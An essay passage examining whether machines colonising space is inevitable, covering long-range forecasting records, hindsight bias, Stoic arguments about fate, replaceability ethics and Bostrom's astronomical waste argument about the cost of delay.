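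Daniel is right that useful forecasts can combine laws with guesses about behaviour. Climate scientists do this by giving separate forecasts for different levels of emissions. Similarly, we can use physics to estimate how long probes of a given speed would take to cross the galaxy, but we know of no law that predicts whether anyone will launch them. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, Sandberg (2021) also thinks that Popper's critique goes too far, and considers how claims about the long-run future could be falsifiable.

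### Forecasting from limits

Hanson gives the strongest reply to Popper in his 2008 chapter on the colonisation frontier. He agrees that important innovations are hard to anticipate. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, and he thinks it is hard to forecast our abilities through even a few more doublings. At that rate, a million years would contain more than 66,000 of them. He therefore assumes that by then our descendants will have long since reached hard limits that we can already identify, such as the speed of light. If they have nothing important left to discover, a forecaster doesn't need to predict discoveries.

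Some limits must arrive fairly soon. Kardashev's figures imply that energy use can't keep growing by even 1% a year for 6,000 years. But people could continue to make discoveries long after that growth slowed.

Hanson then uses competition to work out how colonists at the frontier would behave within those limits. Biologists can reason in a similar way about sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which have very different ancestors but all evolved streamlined bodies because water resists fast movement. Hanson applies the method only to physical matters, such as how colonists travel and use resources. He thinks it is hard to say much about their art, languages or minds.

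We can predict the end state of a gas without knowing the path to it. Suppose you connect a bottle of air to an empty bottle of the same size. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules. Nobody could follow them all, but anyone who knows some physics can predict that the air will spread evenly and its pressure will halve. The bottles fix the volume, the total energy stays the same, and there are vastly more ways for the molecules to be spread out than bunched together. Even with only 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all in the original bottle at a given moment would be about one in 10^30. In Hanson's forecast, physical limits correspond to the bottles, and competition corresponds to the collisions between molecules, which erase the effects of where each one started.

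People differ from molecules in ways that make their future harder to forecast. *Fireside Friday* (2021) criticises theories of history that assume the differences between people in a group average out over long periods. It compares people to used cars, which may be the same model but have different histories and faults. Averages are reliable when each member has only a tiny effect on the total, as each molecule does on the pressure in a bottle. But a single group of people might launch a self-replicating probe whose copies fill a galaxy.

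A gas also loses all trace of its starting arrangement, whereas a civilisation might preserve its early choices through lock-in, in which case its final state would depend on who held power at a particular time. People, unlike molecules, can respond to forecasts. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's account of capitalism's weaknesses and change their practices to avoid a revolution. Rulers who read that a single launch would end their control could likewise act to prevent one.

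Forecasts based on the limits of technology can fail because people may be wrong about those limits. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that the Sun could not keep the Earth habitable for many million years longer unless it had some unknown source of energy. His method was sensible, but the Sun does have such a source. Nuclear fusion, which nobody knew about at the time, will keep it shining for billions of years. The speed of light is a much better established limit than Thomson's was, but a forecast for the next million years depends on many limits holding, including limits on weapons and manufacturing.

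Hanson's method is a good answer to the claim that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. It gives much less support to the claim that expansion is inevitable, because he assumes that the first launches happen.

### The record of long-range forecasts

We can also judge forecasters by their track records. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He searched for studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts, and commissioned a follow-up to one of the most transparent. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

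Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 but didn't say what such machines would be able to do. Others were specific enough to check. Forecasters predicted in 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and in 1980 that the world population would reach 6.35 billion by then. Both figures were only about 3% too high, but carbon dioxide levels and population change slowly and steadily.

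Even precise forecasts are hard to evaluate without knowing how confident the forecaster was. Someone who is right half the time judged her confidence well if she gave each prediction a 50% chance, but was overconfident if she gave each one 90%. The difficulty of the questions also matters. Muehlhauser notes that anyone can build a good record by predicting that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. Few of the old studies compared forecasts with those from a simple alternative method, or gave forecasters much incentive to be accurate.

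The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by giving experts precise questions with fixed answers, so he knew how well random guesses would do. His 2005 results mostly covered forecasts of up to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over that range, although Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had expected. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders.

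Holden Karnofsky describes a simpler test in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He asked Arb Research, a forecasting and research group, to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they had thought seriously about technologies somewhat like advanced AI and were not famous merely for having been right. Asimov and Clarke were correct on a little under half of the predictions that Arb could clearly score, and Heinlein on about a quarter.

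Karnofsky found this record acceptable. It shows that thoughtful people can sometimes foresee technology decades ahead. But getting nearly half right is impressive only if the predictions were difficult, and people can disagree about how difficult they were and which ones came true. That would also be a poor record for anyone who claimed that an outcome was inevitable.

None of this reveals much about forecasts for thousands or millions of years ahead. Suppose an unforeseen change can overturn a forecast at any time. The forecast has an even chance of surviving a million years only if the risk of such a change in any 25-year period is no more than about 1 in 58,000. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was this low, researchers would need roughly 173,000 independent 25-year forecasts, with none overturned. They have far fewer, and forecasts made at the same time are not independent,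 because one surprise can overturn hundreds of them at once.

Medium-range forecasts have a poor record, but longer-range ones aren't necessarily worse. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next January, but they can be confident that January will be colder than July. If expansion is an end state that almost every path leads to, it may be easier to forecast than next year's election. We can't tell from the available record whether it is such an end state.

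### Why experts read the same history differently

Forecasters disagree partly because they have different views of how technology has developed so far. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find this in the dispute between those they call "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it will. In their view, the two groups disagree on three questions that technical expertise can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stall.

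Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about whether progress is exponential. Modis supplied much of the data Kurzweil used to argue that it is, but Modis thinks the same data show the middle of an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell apart from exponential growth. At 1% of its eventual ceiling, it is only 1% below an exponential curve with the same early growth rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below. Forecasters can therefore learn little about the ceiling from the data until growth is close to it, so they have to estimate it in some other way, as Hanson tries to do with physical limits.

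People have made wrong forecasts with both kinds of curve. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. When Fisher and Severini wrote, use was about 92% in the United States and still rising.

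Some forecasters survey experts instead of fitting curves, but Fisher and Severini argue that surveys can hide the same assumptions. Bostrom used surveys to estimate when AI would match human intelligence. About 68% of respondents came from conferences the people behind the surveys had organised, and those who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject. Their agreement could reflect a shared view of history as much as independent evidence.

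Fisher and Severini are less convincing when they suggest that these disputes may never have answers. If a machine does something sceptics called impossible, the sceptics were wrong, whatever anyone thinks about history. But such evidence can settle only what machines can do, not whether growth will continue for ten thousand years or whether a civilisation will choose to expand.

Hecht and Allen observed that belief in inevitability can also affect events. Fisher and Severini point out that companies and governments want to build powerful AI first because they expect it to arrive. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) adds that citizens may see no reason to resist. So if forecasters widely agree that machines will colonise space, their agreement could help cause the expansion, even if it was not good evidence for it beforehand.

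### Hindsight

Knowing how history turned out makes these readings less reliable. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found in 1975 that people who know an outcome overrate how predictable it was, which is called *hindsight bias*. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes a later experiment in which researchers asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood at one of its drawbridges. Among those who had only the information available beforehand, 24% thought the risk was high enough to require precautions. Among those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% did. Warning people about hindsight bias lowered this figure only to 56%.

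The same bias probably makes successful technologies look more inevitable than they were. Few people now imagine a kitchen with a gas refrigerator, but MIT Technology Review attributes the victory of electric refrigerators to the electricity industry's influence. If O'Neill's colonies had been built on schedule, many people would presumably now see them as the obvious next step after Apollo.

Hindsight bias is a reason to give more weight to simultaneous inventions, and to predictions that people wrote down at the time, than to a general impression that history had to go as it did. For example, two people invented the same aluminium process in the same year, which is evidence that the invention didn't depend much on particular people or events, however predictable it feels now. Hindsight bias doesn't show that any particular technology was avoidable.

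Detail can also make a forecast seem more likely than it is. Yudkowsky reports a study in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Similarly, a vivid account of firms, asteroid factories and departing robots may seem more likely than the bare claim that machines will leave the solar system, even though every added detail makes it less likely.

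People also tend to overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen, which makes it seem too likely that every condition for expansion will be met. They tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen, which makes it too easy to dismiss the possibility that one small group somewhere will launch a probe.

### How much confidence is justified

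A forecaster has to allow for the chance that her whole way of thinking about the problem is wrong. Suppose her model gives expansion a 99.9% chance, she is 80% confident in the model, and she would put the chance at 50% if the model is wrong. Her overall probability should be about 90%. To reach 99%, she would need to be more than 98% confident in the model. Nobody has tested a model of expansion well enough to justify that. Hanson claims only a small chance that his assumptions will apply well to even a small share of our descendants.

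Some forecasts deserve much more confidence than others because they depend on little except well-tested physics. For example, a machine from Earth is very unlikely to reach the Andromeda galaxy within two million years, because Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away. Conditional forecasts can also be fairly reliable. If working probes exist, their makers keep launching them and nobody interferes, the probes will probably fill the Milky Way in a small fraction of its age.

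The unconditional claim that machines will colonise the universe depends on discoveries and decisions that nobody can yet foresee, so a probability close to zero or 100% isn't justified. Reasonable people can differ widely between those extremes. Someone living after the first few colonies had founded colonies of their own could be much more confident, because she would no longer have to guess whether anyone could build the probes or would want to send them.

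## What is left to choose if expansion is coming

Someone who is confident that machines will colonise the universe still has to decide what to do about it. Barnett and colleagues discuss a similar decision about AI that fully replaces human workers. They argue that somebody is bound to build it, so the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start. They are writing about jobs, but the same reasoning would apply to self-replicating probes, and would imply that people may as well help launch one if somebody eventually will.

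This leaves out at least two options. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can sometimes delay a technology, so anyone who disliked the outcome could try to put it off. People can also shape something they can't stop, as industrial countries did with railways.

### The idle argument

Ancient philosophers discussed a more general version of this reasoning. Cicero, in *de Fato*, gives the example of a sick man. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to, a doctor won't save him, so calling one is pointless. Philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

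The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the idle argument. He replied that some events are fated only in combination with others. Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia without also being fated to have an opponent. Likewise, the sick man may be fated to recover because he is fated to call the doctor. Hildebrandt (2022) explains in *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* that the idle argument wrongly treats fate as a series of milestones that arrive whatever happens in between.

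Chrysippus's reply works against anyone who says our choices don't matter because the future is already fixed. Machines might be certain to fill the galaxy only because many people will work hard on probes. But some outcomes don't depend on what any one person does. A healthy adult will get over a cold with or without a doctor. People who think expansion is inevitable usually mean it is like the cold, because so many groups could launch a probe. That may be true, but it is a claim about causes and needs its own evidence.

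Hildebrandt defends a later version of the argument, from Alexander of Aphrodisias, which compares the risks of two mistakes. If determinism is true and you reject it, you lose nothing, because you do what you were always going to do. If it is false and you accept it, you may neglect things you could have done. Since nobody knows whether determinism is true, it is safer not to believe in it.

The comparison is less one-sided for expansion. People who wrongly thought expansion was inevitable might miss a chance to prevent or improve it, but people who wrongly thought they could prevent it might enforce a ban for centuries, perhaps with mass surveillance, and only delay it.

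### "Someone else will do it anyway"

An engineer offered a job at a company that builds probes might reason that if she refuses, the company will hire someone else. Whether her choice matters depends on what that person would do. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next-best candidate would have saved nine, the worker saves only one additional life a week by taking the job.

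If you turn down a job, your choice makes no difference to the work only if someone else does the same work, equally well and at the same time. Suppose 1,000 equally productive engineers would finish a project in ten years. With one more, they would finish nearly four days sooner. If the company would otherwise have hired someone 90% as productive, hiring the extra engineer saves about nine hours. The difference is larger when skills are scarce, and a company wouldn't offer vast sums to someone it could easily replace. Drago says that Meta offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, and reportedly had to add another half a billion when the researcher refused.

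The same defence is common in the arms trade. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, calls it the "inconsequence argument", which holds that a particular sale does no extra harm because the regimes will get weapons from somewhere. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen replies that some harms from such sales can add to those another seller would have caused, rather than replace them. Similarly, a new company in a race to launch probes might do more than take another's place, because its arrival could make all its rivals hurry.

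The philosopher Jonathan Glover called self-reinforcing effects spirals, according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019). When a political party loses some support, voting for it looks like a waste, so it loses more. Refusals to work on a technology could also spiral, if each made the next one easier.

Glover also considered harms that many people cause together. In his example, 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for one lunch's worth of harm. Developing a probe would be similar, since thousands of people would each contribute a little. In an election, by contrast, extra votes for a candidate who already has a majority change nothing. If one successful probe is enough to fill the galaxy, later launches may be like those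 extra votes.

A person can be responsible for an act even if a replacement would have done the same thing. If two gunmen fire fatal shots at the same moment, the victim would have died even if one of them hadn't fired, yet both are murderers. MacAskill argues that it can be better to take a morally controversial job and donate the salary than to take a harmless job that pays less. But he doesn't extend this to working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, even if the employer could easily find someone else.

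One of his examples is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler could say that he did far less harm than his replacement would have done, while an engineer who worked just as her replacement would have could say only that she did no more.

### Inevitability as an excuse

Drago thinks people call harmful technologies inevitable to avoid blame for speeding them up. He calls this "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He thinks "the incentives made me do it" is no better a defence than "I was just following orders". He also points out that Mechanize's founders are recruiting engineers to bring about something they say will happen anyway. Marx similarly wrote a pamphlet to help start a revolution he thought was inevitable.

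Chrysippus didn't accept fate as an excuse either. Hildebrandt explains that Chrysippus compared a person to a cylinder on a slope. Somebody has to push the cylinder, but it keeps rolling because of its shape. Similarly, outside events prompt people to act, but their characters determine what they do. The objection that people don't choose their characters would excuse everyone for everything, so it gives no special excuse to people who build technologies that were coming anyway.

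The best answer to Drago is that Barnett and colleagues don't need an excuse if the technology is good. They argue separately that full automation would bring great wealth and medical cures that could help people alive today live much longer. If so, automating work a year sooner could save many people who would otherwise die in that year. Recruiting people to speed something up is also consistent with believing that it would happen eventually.

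This is a reasonable answer, but its case for hurrying depends on benefits that are disputed. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed that wages had a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Mechanize's founders expect people to live on government support, investments or charity instead. Drago doubts that governments and companies would stay generous to people who had lost their economic power. Anyone who wants to hasten expansion into space would likewise have to show that expanding earlier would be better.

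### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to estimate how much an act matters in the long run. *Significance* is the average value per unit of time of the state of affairs the act brings about, and *persistence* is how long that state lasts. *Contingency* is the extent to which it depends on the act. According to *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency*, it can be worked out from the share of the time that the state would have existed anyway. If that share is 90%, the contingency is 10%. Multiplying all three together gives the value of the act:

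value = significance × persistence × contingency

The table applies this to expansion. It assumes that machines are certain to fill the galaxy and will then remain for 10 billion years. The last column is persistence times contingency. The figures are illustrative.

| What a decision changes | Persistence | Contingency | Years due to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether expansion happens | 10 billion years | 0 | 0 |
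| Its start, 1,000 years earlier | 10 billion years | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| Machines' values, which later drift back | 1 million years | 100% | 1 million |
| Machines' values, permanently | 10 billion years | 100% | 10 billion |
| Whether humans keep the Earth, if the chance was already 50% | 1 billion years | 50% | 500 million |

Even if nobody can prevent expansion, people might still affect how good or bad it is. Suppose a decision has a one in a million chance of permanently changing the machines' values, and the new values would be better than the old by as much as a colonised galaxy is better than an empty one. On average, that chance is worth 10,000 years of a colonised galaxy, ten times as much as starting expansion 1,000 years earlier.

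It is uncertain how long the colonists' starting values would last. If error correction preserves them, as Shulman expects, the first launch could matter enormously. But if competition at the frontier removes everything that slows colonists down, different starting values could lead to much the same result. The place of humans may be easier to influence, since it depends partly on conditions on Earth, such as the laws and taxes in Moravec's story.

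Starting sooner may not fill the galaxy any sooner, because later, faster probes could overtake the first ones. In general, choosing to do work that rival companies are already racing to do makes little difference to the outcome. Neglected work, such as deciding what the first probes should value, might make much more.

MacAskill and colleagues don't claim their framework suits every decision. It is hard to apply here because contingency depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe or predict well over billions of years.

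### The cost of delay

The date of expansion matters a great deal to some people. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives humanity loses by colonising space later than it could. He assumes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If machines around each star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes 10^17, the supercluster could support 10^38 people at once. By his estimate, humanity would therefore lose about 10^38 lives for each century of delay, or about 10^29 a second. If the colonists had to be biological, with 10 billion around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

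On these figures, tiny changes in timing seem to matter enormously. If the nine hours the engineer saved brought colonisation forward by the same amount, they would be worth more than 10^17 lives, even on the lower estimate.

But Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total happiness should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically change the start of colonisation by only years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay. On the same assumption, saving the engineer's nine hours would justify only about a one-in-a-trillion increase in risk.

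That comparison assumes colonisation might never happen. But safety would still matter more than speed to a utilitarian who was sure machines would spread, provided people could influence what kind of machines they were. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk covers anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth, as well as anything that would destroy it. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* similarly distinguishes the loss from delayed expansion from the loss from failed or flawed expansion. For example, unconscious machines could fill every galaxy within reach, which a utilitarian would count as an almost total loss.

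The argument depends on several assumptions that critics reject, most importantly that creating an extra happy person is good in the same way as helping someone who already exists. On a *person-affecting* view, our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, so lives that never begin are not a loss to anyone. The philosopher Theron Pummer has explored a version on which future suffering gives us a reason not to create a life, but future happiness doesn't require us to create one. Someone with this view might welcome a delay if colonies would contain a lot of suffering.

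Bostrom accepts that a person-affecting utilitarian would care more about speed, because people alive today might benefit from advanced technology if it came soon. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so if the technology would save everyone still alive when it arrived, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about 16 months. This is the strongest moral case for Barnett and colleagues' wish to hurry, but it would still favour caution if a year's delay made the technology much safer.

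Bostrom also assumes that the new lives would be worth living and that future value counts as much as present value. He says that some discounting of the future would leave his conclusion intact, but even at 1% a year, a one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify about one year of delay instead of 10 million. Some people distrust any argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh everything else.

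### Whether believing in inevitability helps to make it true

The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* argues that some people who call AI inevitable are also imposing it on others. For example, Ohio State University has required students to use AI, and Purdue University has made AI competence a graduation requirement. The newsletter also criticises software updates that add AI features nobody asked for. It quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience".

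These examples show institutions acting on a forecast, but not that AI would have spread much less without that forecast. A university that correctly expected employers to want AI skills might have made the same rule. Better evidence would come from comparing similar organisations that heard different forecasts for reasons unrelated to how useful the technology was.

Whether a forecast can make itself true depends partly on people's incentives. Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both hold back from a dangerous project, and 6 from going ahead whatever the other does. A company that holds back alone gets nothing. Each will hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the other will too. If both are 70% confident, neither goes ahead, but a forecast of a race that lowered their confidence to 50% would cause one. If a company that went ahead alone gained 12 instead of 6,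 each would do better by going ahead whatever it believed, and the forecast would make no difference.

Belief that expansion is inevitable could affect efforts to ban interstellar probes more than efforts to launch them, because few people would support a ban they thought was hopeless. But the first launch may be centuries away, and the people or machines around then will have their own beliefs. Today's beliefs would matter then mainly if they shaped something lasting, such as the institutions that exist when interstellar probes become possible.
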